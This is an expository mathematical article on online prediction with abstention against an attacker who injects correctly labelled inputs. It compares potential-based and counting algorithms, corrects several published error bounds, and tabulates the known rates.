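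Their proposition bounds the mistakes by $k$ and the charged abstentions by $2k \log T$. However, the proof allows $2k$ mistakes and uses only $k$ thresholds for the $k$ intervals, which have $2k$ ends. A direct count shows that the mistake bound is right but the abstention bound should be about twice as large.

We can bound the learner's mistakes by counting how often the label changes across the inputs seen so far, read from left to right. This count starts at zero, never falls as new inputs arrive, and can't exceed $2k$, because the target changes label only at the ends of its intervals. Each mistake puts a 1 between two 0s or a 0 between two 1s, which adds two changes, so the learner makes at most $k$ mistakes. An attacker can force all $k$ by first injecting inputs labelled 0 between the intervals and then one input inside each interval.

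For the abstentions, suppose the learner abstains on a clean input. Its neighbours have different labels, so an end of a true interval lies somewhere between them. The learner has seen nothing between the new input and that end, which makes the new input the closest clean input to that end on its side. There are at most $2k$ ends, each with at most one closest clean input on either side, so at most $4k$ of the first $n$ clean inputs fit this description. By exchangeability, the newest is one of them with probability at most $4k/n$. Together, the two bounds are

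$$\text{mistakes} \le k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{charged abstentions}] \le 4k(1 + \ln T).$$

Injections can hurt this rule in a way they can't hurt the disagreement rule. An injected 1 in a long stretch of 0s makes the learner abstain on later inputs on both sides of it that it would otherwise have answered. But a clean input that causes an abstention must still be the closest one to some end, so the bound also holds against an adaptive attacker.

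In the example with two intervals and a million rounds, the learner now makes at most two mistakes and averages at most about 115 charged abstentions. Under the disagreement rule, it would most likely have abstained a million times.

The saving is so large because the learner risks a mistake only where a mistake would be informative. A wrong answer between two neighbours with matching labels reveals two label changes that the learner didn't know about, and the target has at most $2k$ of them. The learner abstains when the neighbours' labels differ, because a wrong answer there might only move the estimated end of an interval slightly, and an attacker could force such mistakes indefinitely, as in the midpoint attack.

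This rule depends on the inputs lying on a line, where each has a neighbour on either side. For other classes, the learner needs a more general measure of how much a mistake would reveal. Shattering probabilities provide one when the learner knows the clean distribution.

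## How few errors are possible when the clean distribution is known?

A learner that knows the clean distribution can keep its mistakes and charged abstentions to order $d \log T$ in total, however many inputs the attacker injects. For some classes, every learner makes at least this many errors, up to a constant factor, even with no attacker. To achieve the bound, the learner measures how much the hypotheses in the version space disagree, and answers only where a wrong answer would cut that measure by a fixed fraction.

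### Shattering probabilities

A learner that follows the disagreement rule checks only whether the label of one input is still open. Goel and colleagues also consider whether the labels of several inputs are open at once. For a version space $V$ and independent clean inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the $k$-th shattering probability is

$$\rho_k(V) = \Pr\left[V \text{ shatters } \{X_1, \dots, X_k\}\right].$$

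A draw in which two inputs coincide does not count as shattered. By convention, $\rho_0(V)$ is 1 whenever $V$ is nonempty. The probability that a clean input lands in the disagreement region is $\rho_1(V)$. For $k > d$, $\rho_k(V)$ is zero because the class shatters no set that large. Removing hypotheses from $V$ can lower these probabilities but never raise them.

Intervals show why $\rho_1$ is not enough. Suppose clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner has seen the 99 inputs 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 0.99, all labelled 0. A tiny interval could still lie between any two neighbouring inputs, so every new input has an open label. This means $\rho_1$ is still 1, and the disagreement rule measures no progress. But two new inputs can both have label 1 only if they fall in the same gap, since an interval that reached into two gaps would contain one of the 0s. There are 100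 gaps of width 0.01, so $\rho_2$ has fallen from 1 before the first input to $100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$.

The idea comes from active learning, where a learner sees unlabelled inputs and chooses which labels to request. Heinzler describes an earlier algorithm by Hanneke that requests a label when a shattered set of random inputs would probably remain shattered after adding the new input. Its guarantees depended on the distribution and applied only in the long run. Goel and colleagues obtained bounds for every distribution and every finite number of rounds.

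### The one-point inequality

Take a new input $x$. Write $V_0$ for the hypotheses in $V$ that label it 0 and $V_1$ for those that label it 1. Now draw a set $A$ of $k$ clean inputs. If $V_0$ or $V_1$ shatters $A$, then so does $V$, which contains them both. If $V_0$ and $V_1$ both shatter $A$, then $V$ shatters $A$ together with $x$, because $V_0$ supplies every labelling of $A$ with $x$ labelled 0 and $V_1$ supplies every labelling with $x$ labelled 1. Averaging over $A$ gives

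$$\rho_k(V_0) + \rho_k(V_1) \;\le\; \rho_k(V) + \sigma_k(V, x),$$

where $\sigma_k(V,x)$ is the chance that $V$ shatters $x$ together with $k$ fresh clean inputs.

In the interval example, let $x$ be 0.505. Label 0 leaves $\rho_1$ at 1. Label 1 confines the interval to the gap between 0.50 and 0.51, so $\rho_1$ drops to 0.01. The two values sum to 1.01, which is $\rho_1(V) = 1$ plus the 0.01 chance that a fresh input lands in the same gap as $x$.

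This much is true of any input, injected or clean. If $x$ is itself a clean draw, then $x$ and $A$ together are $k+1$ independent clean inputs, so $\sigma_k(V,x)$ averages to $\rho_{k+1}(V)$. Suppose both labels would keep at least 60% of $\rho_k(V)$. Then the left side is at least $1.2\,\rho_k(V)$, and $\sigma_k(V,x)$ must be at least $0.2\,\rho_k(V)$. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, gives

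$$\Pr_{x \text{ clean}}\left[\min\{\rho_k(V_0), \rho_k(V_1)\} \ge 0.6\,\rho_k(V)\right] \;\le\; 5\,\frac{\rho_{k+1}(V)}{\rho_k(V)}.$$

When $\rho_{k+1}$ is tiny compared with $\rho_k$, nearly every clean input has one label that would cut $\rho_k$ substantially. The learner can answer with the other label, and if that answer is wrong, $\rho_k$ falls substantially. An attacker can easily find an input where neither label would cut $\rho_k$ by much, but the learner may abstain on it without penalty.

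### One level at a time

The 2023 algorithm applies this inequality to one value of $k$, called the level, starting from $k = d$. In each round the learner does the following:

1. It computes $\rho_k(V_0)$ and $\rho_k(V_1)$ for the new input.
2. If both are at least $0.6\,\rho_k(V)$, it abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label that has the larger value.
3. It removes the hypotheses that disagree with the revealed label.
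4. If $\rho_k(V)$ is now at most $T^{-k}$, it moves down to level $k-1$.

At level 0 the learner follows the disagreement rule for the rest of the run.

Each mistake at level $k$ multiplies $\rho_k$ by at most 0.6. Since $\rho_k$ starts at 1 or less and the level ends when it reaches $T^{-k}$, the level can have at most about $k \ln T / \ln(1/0.6)$ mistakes, which is just under $2k \ln T$. Summing over levels 1 to $d$ gives a total of at most about $(d^2 + d)\ln T$.

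While the learner is at level $k$, $\rho_{k+1}$ is at most $T^{-(k+1)}$, because otherwise the learner would not have left level $k+1$. As long as $\rho_k$ is above $T^{-k}$, the ratio in the one-point inequality is at most $1/T$, so the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most $5/T$.

Goel and colleagues state the bounds as $d^2 \log T$ expected mistakes and $6d$ expected charged abstentions. The mistake bound is slightly too small, because the sum in their proof comes to $d^2 + d - 2$ rather than $d^2$. That sum also leaves out level 1, which the proof treats as free of mistakes although the learner still guesses there. The abstention bound is larger than necessary, because the proof counts all $T$ rounds for every level although the levels share them. If the learner moves down as many levels as it can before each round, a chance of $5/T$ per round adds up to at most 5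 expected charged abstentions, whatever $d$ is.

Heinzler's thesis restates the algorithm with its two phases written out separately, to make clear that guessing continues through level 1 and the disagreement rule takes over at level 0. It keeps the 2023 bounds and refers to the original paper for the proof. The thesis also repairs, in detail, errors in another algorithm by Goel and colleagues, which is for classes of VC dimension 1 when the clean distribution is unknown.

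The number of charged abstentions can depend heavily on when the learner stops guessing. Suppose a million clean inputs are equally likely, and the class contains the rule that labels them all 0 and, for each input, the rule that labels only that one 1. This class has VC dimension 1, and its inputs form a star set like the one on which the disagreement rule made about 632,000 charged abstentions in a million rounds. At level 1, label 0 for a new input leaves $\rho_1$ almost unchanged, while label 1 would determine all the remaining labels. The learner therefore answers 0 each time and errs at most once. The pseudocode in Yu and Blanchard's review of the algorithm stops guessing as soon as the learner reaches level 1, which for this class happens in the first round, so the learner would again make about 632,000 charged abstentions. Their prose description correctly has the learner continue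 until $\rho_1$ is at most $1/T$.

### All levels at once

The factor $d^2$ arises because the count starts again at each level. By the time the learner has pushed $\rho_{10}$ down to $T^{-10}$, $\rho_9$ may still be close to 1, and the learner needs a new allowance of mistakes to reduce it. Goel and colleagues conjectured that the true dependence on $d$ is linear, and suggested choosing the level afresh in every round. Blanchard and colleagues proved the conjecture by combining all the levels into a single potential:

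$$\Theta_\beta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V).$$

The learner chooses $\beta > 0$ in advance. In each round it computes the potentials of $V_0$ and $V_1$. If both exceed $\frac34\Theta_\beta(V)$, it abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label that keeps the larger potential. After a mistake, it removes the hypotheses that gave the wrong label.

If all the remaining hypotheses agree on an input, one of the two potentials is zero and the learner gives the agreed label. So it abstains only in part of the disagreement region.

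**Mistakes.** Since the target stays in $V$, the term for $k=0$ is always 1, and the potential never falls below 1. At the start it is at most $1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^d$, which is at most $(1+\beta)^d$. When the learner errs, the correct label is the one that keeps the smaller potential. That potential is at most $\frac34\Theta_\beta(V)$, or the learner would have abstained. After $M$ mistakes,

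$$1 \;\le\; \left(\tfrac34\right)^M (1+\beta)^d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \;\le\; \frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

There is no probability in this argument. The bound holds on every run, including one in which the attacker chooses every input.

**Charged abstentions.** Multiply the one-point inequality for each $k$ by $\beta^k$ and add the results. The term for $k = d$ drops out, because $V$ cannot shatter $d+1$ inputs:

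$$\Theta_\beta(V_0) + \Theta_\beta(V_1) - \Theta_\beta(V) \;\le\; \sum_{k<d} \sigma_k(V,x)\,\beta^k.$$

If the learner abstains, the potentials of $V_0$ and $V_1$ add up to more than $\frac32\Theta_\beta(V)$, so the sum on the right is more than $\frac12\Theta_\beta(V)$. For a clean input the average of that sum is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \beta^k \rho_{k+1}(V) \;=\; \frac1\beta \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta^j \rho_j(V) \;\le\; \frac{\Theta_\beta(V)}{\beta}.$$

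By Markov's inequality, the sum exceeds $\frac12\Theta_\beta(V)$ with probability at most $2/\beta$. The learner therefore makes, on average, at most $2T/\beta$ abstentions that count as errors over $T$ rounds.

The weights $\beta^k$ make the second proof work. Adding a clean input to a shattered set of size $k$ produces a shattered set of size $k+1$, which already appears in the potential with a weight $\beta$ times larger. The possible extensions at all levels therefore add up to at most $1/\beta$ of the potential, so the proof doesn't need a separate allowance for each level.

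Adapting doesn't help the attacker here. It commits before each clean draw, and $V$ depends only on earlier rounds, so each clean input is independent of $V$. This holds even if the attacker postpones choosing the target, as long as some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels it has given.

The algorithm as printed learns only from mistakes, so it needs no labels after abstentions. A learner that sees those labels can use them to remove hypotheses without weakening either bound, because removing hypotheses never raises the potential.

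### The bounds in numbers

The comparison of bounds below uses $d = 10$, a million rounds and $\beta = T$. The cut-off is the share of the measure that both labels must keep for the learner to abstain.

| Algorithm | Mistakes, at most | Expected charged abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, bounds as stated | 1,382 | 60 |
| 2023, with level 1 counted and rounds shared | 1,520 | 5 |
| 2026, cut-off 3/4 | 480 | 2 |
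| 2026, cut-off 0.6 | 270 | 5 |

The last row follows from the same proof. For a cut-off $c$ between 1/2 and 1, a mistake multiplies the potential by at most $c$, and the chance of abstaining on a clean input is at most $1/((2c-1)\beta)$. Setting $c = 0.6$, as in 2023, isolates the effect of the new potential. The bound on abstentions stays at 5, and the bound on mistakes falls by a factor of about 5.5, because the earlier allowances at the ten levels were proportional to 1, 2, ..., 10, which sum to 55 instead of 10.

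The learner can also trade one kind of error for the other by changing $\beta$. With the cut-off at 3/4 and $d = 10$, each tenfold increase in $\beta$ adds 80 to the bound on mistakes and divides the bound on charged abstentions by ten. The sum of the two bounds is smallest near $\beta = 57{,}500$, where they are about 381 mistakes and 35 charged abstentions. At $\beta = 100{,}000{,}000$ they are 640 and 0.02, so there is at least a 98% chance that the learner never abstains on a clean input in the whole run.

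### Thresholds and intervals

For thresholds with uniform clean inputs, let $w$ be the width of the interval in which the target could still lie. Then $\rho_1 = w$ and all higher shattering probabilities are zero, so the potential is $1 + \beta w$. A new input in this interval splits it into parts of width $u$ and $w - u$, with $u$ the smaller. One label leaves a potential of $1 + \beta u$ and the other leaves $1 + \beta(w-u)$. The learner abstains if

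$$1 + \beta u > \tfrac34(1 + \beta w).$$

Since $u$ is at most $w/2$, the learner can abstain only if $\beta w < 1$. While the undecided interval is wider than $1/\beta$, the learner always answers and picks the label that leaves the wider part, which is the same as using the midpoint as a cut-off. Once $\beta w$ is below 1/3, it abstains throughout the interval.

The learner starts like the always-answering learner in the eight-round example and ends like the abstaining one. The midpoint attack works only for a while, because every mistake at least halves the interval. With $\beta$ at one million, 20 halvings bring $\beta w$ below 1. After that, an attacker can force at most two more mistakes, with inputs near the ends of the interval, so the total is at most 22, compared with 48 from the general bound. A clean input lands in an interval narrower than $1/\beta$ less than once in a million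 rounds on average, so the expected number of charged abstentions is below 1.

On the eight inputs of that example, with $\beta = 8$ and every label used, the learner answers the first five and errs on the injected inputs 0.57 and 0.65. By round 6 the undecided interval has width $w = 0.08$, so $\beta w = 0.64$, and the learner abstains on 0.605. It then labels 0.9 correctly and abstains on 0.59. It makes two mistakes and no charged abstentions, the same as the learner that followed the disagreement rule.

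Knowing the distribution helps little for thresholds. Over a million rounds, the potential-based rule makes at most 22 mistakes and one expected charged abstention, while the disagreement rule makes at most 29 expected charged abstentions.

The benefit comes with richer classes. In the interval example with 99 inputs labelled 0, the potential is $1 + \beta + 0.01\beta^2$. If the new input 0.505 has label 0, $\rho_2$ falls only to 0.00995. If it has label 1, $\rho_1$ falls to 0.01 and $\rho_2$ to 0.00005, because two further inputs can then both be open only if they lie within the gap on opposite sides of 0.505. When $\beta$ is one million, label 1 would leave about 0.5% of the potential, so the learner answers 0, whereas the disagreement rule would make it abstain. If the answer is wrong, the potential falls by a factor of 200, which uses as much of the learner's allowance as 18 ordinary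 mistakes.

This generalizes the rule of answering when an input lies between neighbours with matching labels to inputs that don't have to lie on a line. The drop in potential measures how much a mistake would reveal.

### Why some errors are unavoidable

No learner can avoid errors of order $\log T$ on thresholds, even if it knows the clean distribution and there is no attacker. An example is when the target is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and every input is a uniform clean draw.

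Before the $n$-th input, the $n-1$ earlier inputs and the target divide the line into $n+1$ pieces with an average width of $1/(n+1)$. The undecided interval consists of the two pieces next to the target, so its average width is $2/(n+1)$. Given the labels so far, the target is equally likely to be anywhere in that interval.

Suppose the new input lands in the undecided interval, which has width $w$, and splits it into two parts. The best answer is wrong with probability equal to the smaller part's share of $w$, which averages 1/4. Abstaining counts as one full error, so it is never better than answering. The new input lands in the interval with probability $w$, so the expected error in round $n$ is at least a quarter of the average width, or $1/(2(n+1))$. Over the whole run,

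$$\mathbb{E}[\text{errors}] \;\ge\; \sum_{n=1}^{T} \frac{1}{2(n+1)} \;\approx\; \tfrac12(\ln T - 0.42).$$

For a million rounds this is 6.7. Because this is an average over targets, every learner has at least one threshold on which its expected number of errors is at least that high.

The same argument shows that the factor $d$ is unavoidable. It applies to a line divided into $d$ equal segments, each with its own threshold, drawn independently. This class has VC dimension $d$, because it shatters one input from each segment but never two from the same segment. Labels in one segment don't help predict labels in another, and each segment receives about $T/d$ of the inputs. The expected total is therefore at least about $\frac d2(\ln(T/d) - 0.42)$, or 55 for $d = 10$ and a million rounds. The best total from the potential with a cut-off of 3/4 was about 416.

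When the clean distribution is known, an attacker who injects inputs can increase the worst-case number of errors over classes of a given VC dimension by at most a constant factor.

### What the learner must know and compute

The mistake bound depends much less on the distribution than the other bound does. It holds even if the learner computes the potential from a completely wrong distribution, because its proof uses only the facts that shattering probabilities are at most 1 and never rise. In the example with $d = 10$, such a learner still makes at most 480 mistakes.

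The abstention bound requires the right distribution, though it tolerates moderate errors. If no set of inputs is more than $C$ times as likely under the true clean distribution as under the assumed one, the expected charged abstentions are at most $2CT/\beta$. But $C$ can be very large. Suppose the learner assumes uniform inputs and sets $\beta$ to one million, while the clean inputs all lie within 0.00000005 of a threshold at 0.6. The attacker injects 0.5999999 and then 0.6000001, and the learner gets both wrong. The undecided interval is now 0.0000002 wide and contains every clean input. Its probability under the uniform distribution is negligible, so the learner abstains there. If it learns only from mistakes, it abstains on every clean input for the rest of the run. If it also uses the labels it sees after abstaining, its charged abstentions are limited to about 29 by the argument for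 the disagreement rule, so a learner that sees every label should use them all.

Approximate shattering probabilities would be enough, and Yu and Blanchard put the tolerable error at about 5% of each value. But the relevant values can be as small as $T^{-d}$, which is $10^{-60}$ for $d = 10$ and a million rounds. That is far too small to estimate by drawing sets of clean inputs and counting how many are shattered.

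Another obstacle is that computing the potential would typically take time exponential in $d$, as Blanchard and colleagues note. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists. For example, 1,000 possible clean inputs, all equally likely, form about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten. A direct calculation of $\rho_{10}$ would have to check up to 1,024 labellings of each set, and repeat this for both labels of every new input.

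## What changes when the clean distribution is unknown?

The potential-based learner computes shattering probabilities from the clean distribution. A learner that doesn't know that distribution has only its history, and the attacker may have chosen most of the inputs in it. The best guarantees then grow like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\log T$, and for some classes of VC dimension 1 no learner can do better. The algorithms that achieve this rate count how many past inputs a mistake would settle, instead of trying to estimate the clean distribution.

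### Why the history can't stand in for the distribution

Goel and colleagues considered a natural way to estimate shattering probabilities from a history $S$ of $n$ labelled inputs. The learner sets aside a group $U$ of $k$ inputs and checks whether the hypotheses that agree with the other $n-k$ labels shatter $U$. The estimate is the share of groups that pass:

$$\tilde\rho_k(S) = \binom{n}{k}^{-1} \sum_{U \subseteq S,\ |U| = k} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the hypotheses that fit } S \setminus U \text{ shatter } U\right].$$

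On clean data this estimates the right quantity, because the inputs in $U$ are fresh draws, independent of the other $n-k$. With thresholds and 100 clean inputs, only the two inputs next to the boundary have open labels when left out, so $\tilde\rho_1$ is 0.02. This matches the average width of the gap that 99 uniform inputs leave around the boundary.

Blanchard and colleagues show how repeated copies of one input ruin the estimate. Suppose the attacker injects the input 0 another 900 times. If any one copy is left out, its label isn't open, because the other copies still determine it. The estimate falls to 2/1,000 and approaches zero as more copies are added, but the gap stays as wide as before. Deleting duplicates wouldn't help, because 900 different inputs far below the threshold have the same effect.

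A wrong estimate can cause many abstentions on clean inputs. Suppose the target labels every input 0 in the earlier class, which has a million equally likely inputs and rules that each label at most one input 1. The attacker injects one input twice at the start. Leaving out either copy changes nothing, so $\tilde\rho_1$ is 0, although a clean input has an open label with probability 99.9999%. If the 2023 level-based algorithm used this estimate, it would switch permanently to the disagreement rule and, as before, abstain on most of the clean inputs in a million rounds.

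### Attackable points

Goel and colleagues avoid estimation by asking which clean inputs an attacker could make the learner abstain on. Let $S$ be a set of correctly labelled inputs. An input $x$ in $S$ is attackable if, for some set $A$ of correctly labelled injections, the learner would abstain on $x$ after seeing $A$ and the rest of $S$.

Suppose the learner's decisions don't depend on the order of its history, and no set of clean inputs contains more than $a$ attackable ones. The learner abstains on the $n$-th clean input only if that input is attackable among the first $n$. Because the clean inputs are exchangeable, this happens with probability at most $a/n$. Summing these probabilities as before gives at most $a(1 + \ln T)$ expected charged abstentions. For thresholds under the disagreement rule, $a$ is 2.

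This argument allows injections tailored to $x$, which makes the attacker stronger than the real one, who must commit before the learner's next clean input is drawn. Edelman and Goel suggest that faster rates might be possible for some classes against a more restricted attacker, but that proving this would probably take a different technique.

A learner that always answers has no attackable inputs, but it can make a mistake in every round. The learner therefore needs a rule that leaves few inputs attackable and still makes progress with every mistake, whatever the attacker injects.

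### Classes of VC dimension 1

The 2023 algorithm for VC dimension 1 relies on a structure theorem by Shai Ben-David. For example, suppose a tree of nested folders may contain a certain file. The inputs are the folders, and a folder has label 1 if the file is anywhere inside it. The folders labelled 1 form a chain, each containing the next, and any folder that contains one of them is also labelled 1.

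Ben-David proved that every class of VC dimension 1 has this structure after relabelling. There is a reference hypothesis $f$ in the class and a tree ordering of the inputs, in which the inputs above any given input form a chain. For every hypothesis $h$ in the class, the inputs on which $h$ and $f$ disagree form a chain, and if an input is in that chain, so is every input above it. In the folder example, $f$ labels every folder 0, which is correct if there is no file. For thresholds, $f$ can also label everything 0, and the tree is a single branch running from right to left.

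After relabelling, $f$ gives every input label 0. Call a past input unsettled if its label doesn't follow from the other past inputs labelled 1. The learner ignores labels of 0 in this definition. In each round it does the following:

1. If all remaining hypotheses agree on the new input, it gives their label.
2. Otherwise, it counts the past inputs that would be unsettled if the new input had label 0.
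3. If the count is at least $\alpha$, it answers 0. If not, it abstains.

For example, suppose the learner knows that the file is in the folder Documents and has seen 300 of its subfolders, all labelled 0. Another subfolder arrives. If its label is 0, Documents and the 300 subfolders all stay unsettled, so the count is 301. If its label is 1, that label alone settles all 301, because Documents must contain the file and the other subfolders can't. With $\alpha = 269$, the learner answers 0.

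Each wrong answer permanently settles at least $\alpha$ past inputs, and each round adds at most one unsettled input, so the learner makes at most $T/\alpha$ mistakes. Repeating an input can't lower the count, because the learner doesn't divide by the length of the history.

Any set contains at most about $\alpha$ attackable inputs, so the expected number of penalized abstentions is at most about $\alpha \ln T$. This part of the proof requires the attacker to fix the target in advance, which the bounds for a known distribution do not require.

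The theorem and its proof use different values of $\alpha$. The theorem sets $\alpha = \sqrt T$ and bounds the expected numbers of mistakes and charged abstentions by order $\sqrt{T \log T}$, but with that value the proof gives a weaker bound for charged abstentions, of order $\sqrt T \log T$. The proof uses $\alpha = \sqrt{T/\log T}$, which gives order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for both. Over a million rounds, that is $\alpha \approx 269$, and the bounds are about 3,700 mistakes and 3,700 charged abstentions. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, they would be 1,000 mistakes and about 13,800 charged abstentions. For a known distribution, the corresponding bounds were 48 and 2.

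Heinzler states the theorem with the smaller $\alpha$, halves the mistake bound from $2T/\alpha$ to $T/\alpha$, and corrects the count of attackable inputs. The 2023 proof starts from the attackable input that branches off the target's chain at the lowest point. According to that proof, all other attackable inputs appear in that input's count. But the attacker can inject inputs labelled 1 down to that point, and these may settle inputs that branch off higher up. Heinzler starts from the input that branches off highest. Any injected 1 below its branching point would settle it, so an attack on it must leave the others unsettled.

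Heinzler also found an error in the first version of the algorithm, which could answer with either label and chose the one with the larger count. On thresholds with more than $\alpha$ past inputs labelled 0, it would answer 1 for every new input in the gap. A wrong answer there settles nothing, so an attacker could cause one in every round. When the label is open, the revised algorithm answers only with the reference label.

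For thresholds, the revised algorithm is the same as the disagreement rule, because the count never exceeds 1. On the class with at most one input labelled 1, it abstains on roughly the first 269 new inputs and then answers 0, while the disagreement rule makes hundreds of thousands of charged abstentions.

### Axis-aligned rectangles

Goel and colleagues use a similar count for rectangles in $p$ dimensions. The learner answers 0 until it sees its first 1, then tracks the smallest rectangle containing all inputs labelled 1 so far. If a new input lies outside this rectangle and the past labels don't determine its label, the learner considers how the rectangle would have to stretch to include it. It counts the past inputs that the stretch would pass in at least one coordinate, answers 0 if the count is at least $\alpha$, and abstains otherwise.

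If the answer 0 is wrong, the rectangle stretches, and one coordinate of each of those inputs can no longer count as evidence. Each input has only $p$ coordinates, so there are at most $pT/\alpha + 1$ mistakes, where the extra one is for the first input labelled 1.

In the 2023 proof, there are at most $2(\alpha + p)$ attackable inputs, and the bounds on both error counts are of order $\sqrt{pT\log T}$, plus a smaller term for abstentions. In Heinzler's more detailed proof, the limit is $2p(\alpha+1)$ attackable inputs. The larger number is needed because an input labelled 0 may lie outside the true rectangle in only one coordinate, so each of the $2p$ sides can have its own group of about $\alpha$ attackable inputs. This raises the bounds to order $p\sqrt{T\log T}$. For ten dimensions and a million rounds, the mistake bound rises from about 11,800 to 37,200.

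### Small sets that force progress

Both algorithms count single past inputs that a mistake would settle. Edelman and Goel generalized this to groups of $k$ past inputs. They give each group $U$ a score between 0 and $c$ for how much the labels outside $U$ leave undecided about it. Their potential is the sum of these scores over all such groups in the history.

When a new input has an open label, the learner computes how much each label would lower the potential. If the larger drop is at least $\alpha$, it predicts the label with the smaller drop, and otherwise it abstains. A mistake therefore lowers the potential by at least $\alpha$.

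The score must satisfy two conditions. First, additional labels must never raise it. Second, any $m$ correctly labelled inputs must contain a group $U$ of size $k$ and a further input $x$ such that the wrong label for $x$ would lower the score of $U$ by at least 1 or contradict the labels in $U$. This must hold whatever correctly labelled inputs the attacker adds. Edelman and Goel call such groups robust witnesses.

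In the folder example, $k = 1$ and $m = 3$ are enough. Of any three folders, two have the same label. If both have label 1, one contains the other, and changing the outer folder's label to 0 would contradict the inner folder's label. If both have label 0 and one contains the other, changing the inner folder's label to 1 would contradict the outer folder's label. If both have label 0 and neither contains the other, changing the label of the one that branches off higher to 1 would determine the other's label.

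**Mistakes.** A new input creates at most $\binom{t-1}{k-1}$ new groups in round $t$, each with a score of at most $c$. Over the whole run, the potential can gain at most $c\binom{T}{k}$, and each mistake removes at least $\alpha$:

$$\text{mistakes} \;\le\; \frac{c\,T^k}{k!\,\alpha}.$$

**Charged abstentions.** Suppose a set contains $n$ attackable inputs. Every $m$ of them contain a witness, so by counting, some attackable input $x$ has at least about $(n/m)^k$ groups as witnesses. The wrong label for $x$ would lower the scores of all these groups, while new groups containing $x$ could add back at most about $cT^{k-1}$. Since the learner abstains only if the net drop is below $\alpha$, $n$ can't be large. Exchangeability then gives

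$$\mathbb{E}[\text{charged abstentions}] \;\le\; e\,m\left(\alpha + cT^{k-1}\right)^{1/k}\ln T,$$

where $e \approx 2.72$. The best choice of $\alpha$ makes the total grow like $T^{k/(k+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

With $k=1$, this gives $\sqrt T$ for VC dimension 1 and for rectangles. For VC dimension 1, the general proof gives an abstention bound about eight times larger than the specialized proof does. But it reduces the analysis of a new class to finding a suitable score.

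### Inference dimension and certificate dimension

One source of scores is inference dimension, which Kane and colleagues introduced in 2017 for active learning. It applies to classes in which each hypothesis is the sign of a real-valued function, such as the signed distance from the boundary for a linear rule. Suppose a learner knows the labels of several inputs and, for each pair, which has the larger function value. The inference dimension is the smallest $q$ such that, for every hypothesis and every $q$ inputs, this information about some $q-1$ of them determines the label of the remaining one.

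Thresholds have inference dimension 3 because, of any three inputs, two have the same label, and the label of the one closer to the boundary determines the label of the other. Two inputs are not enough because they can lie on opposite sides of the boundary, in which case neither label determines the other.

Edelman and Goel prove a total error bound of order $q\,T^{1-1/q}$, up to logarithmic factors, for classes with inference dimension $q$. Half-planes, the linear rules in two dimensions, have inference dimension 5, so the bound for them grows like $T^{4/5}$. In three or more dimensions, the inference dimension of linear rules is infinite unless the numbers have limited precision or the inputs lie at least a minimum distance from the boundary.

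For thresholds, this approach gives an error bound of $T^{2/3}$, although the disagreement rule makes only about $2\ln T$ errors. Recording all labels and comparisons for $q-1$ inputs requires larger groups than necessary, so Edelman and Goel introduced certificate dimension, which lets the analyst choose what to record.

A certificate assigns one of finitely many values to each hypothesis and group of $q-1$ inputs. A class has certificate dimension $q$ if, for some certificate and some $m$, any $m$ correctly labelled inputs contain an input $x$ and a group of $q-1$ others such that the group's certificate value and the labels of the $m-1$ inputs other than $x$ together determine the label of $x$. A group's score is the number of certificate values still possible for it. The wrong label for $x$ would rule out the group's true value, lowering the group's score by at least 1. The error bound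 again grows like $T^{1-1/q}$, but $q$ can be smaller.

Half-planes have certificate dimension 3 once the learner has seen an input with each label. The learner can reach that point with at most two mistakes and no abstentions by predicting the only label it has seen so far. The certificate for two inputs records whether the first input's signed distance from the boundary is larger than, smaller than or equal to the second's, so it has three possible values. It works with $m = 7$.

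For example, suppose the target gives label 1 to every point on or above the line $y = 0.9 - 0.7x$ and label 0 to every point below it. The learner has seen $(0,1)$, $(1,0.5)$ and $(1,1.5)$ with label 1 and $(1,0)$ with label 0. The next input is $(2,1)$, which the target labels 1. The earlier examples don't determine this label, because the line $y = 0.6x - 0.15$ also fits them and would give $(2,1)$ label 0.

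But $(1,0.5)$ is a weighted average of $(0,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,0)$, with weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If both $(2,1)$ and $(1,0)$ had label 0, $(1,0.5)$ would have to be closer to the boundary than $(0,1)$, although it is farther away under the target. Before the label of $(2,1)$ appears, all three orderings of $(1,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$ are possible. Label 0 would leave only one, cutting the pair's score from 3 to 1. When label 0 would cut the scores of enough pairs like this, the learner answers 1.

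The proof that seven inputs always suffice uses Radon's theorem, by which any four points in the plane can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. Four of the seven inputs must have the same label. If one of them lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, their labels determine its label. Otherwise the four form a quadrilateral, and either the labels or a comparison like the one above determines the label of one corner.

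The resulting bound for half-planes grows like $T^{2/3}$. Edelman and Goel had announced this rate in an earlier version of *Optimal Lower Bounds and New Upper Bounds for Sequential Prediction with Abstention*. Blum and colleagues had shown in 2021 that half-planes aren't robustly learnable under clean-label attacks without abstention. In their setting, though, an attacker may use many injected inputs to cause an error on one test input, and that one error adds little to the total number of errors over the whole run.

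The constants in the bound are large. With the values in the proof, the bound for half-planes exceeds one million errors in a million rounds for every choice of $\alpha$, so it guarantees nothing at that length. For a billion rounds, the bound is about 12% of the rounds.

### Which rates have improved since

Later in 2026, Yu and Blanchard gave the first bound for every class of finite VC dimension $d$, of order $T^{3/4}$ against an oblivious attacker, and a similar bound for linear rules in any dimension against an adaptive attacker. For half-planes, this was weaker than the earlier $T^{2/3}$ bound. In November, Blanchard and colleagues lowered the general bound for oblivious attackers to order $\sqrt{dT}$, which also improved the rate for half-planes. Their method also counts groups of past inputs.

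| Class | Adaptive attacker, by February 2026 | Oblivious attacker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Rectangles in $p$ dimensions | $p\sqrt{T\log T}$ | $\sqrt{pT}$ |
| Half-planes | $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors | $\sqrt T$ |

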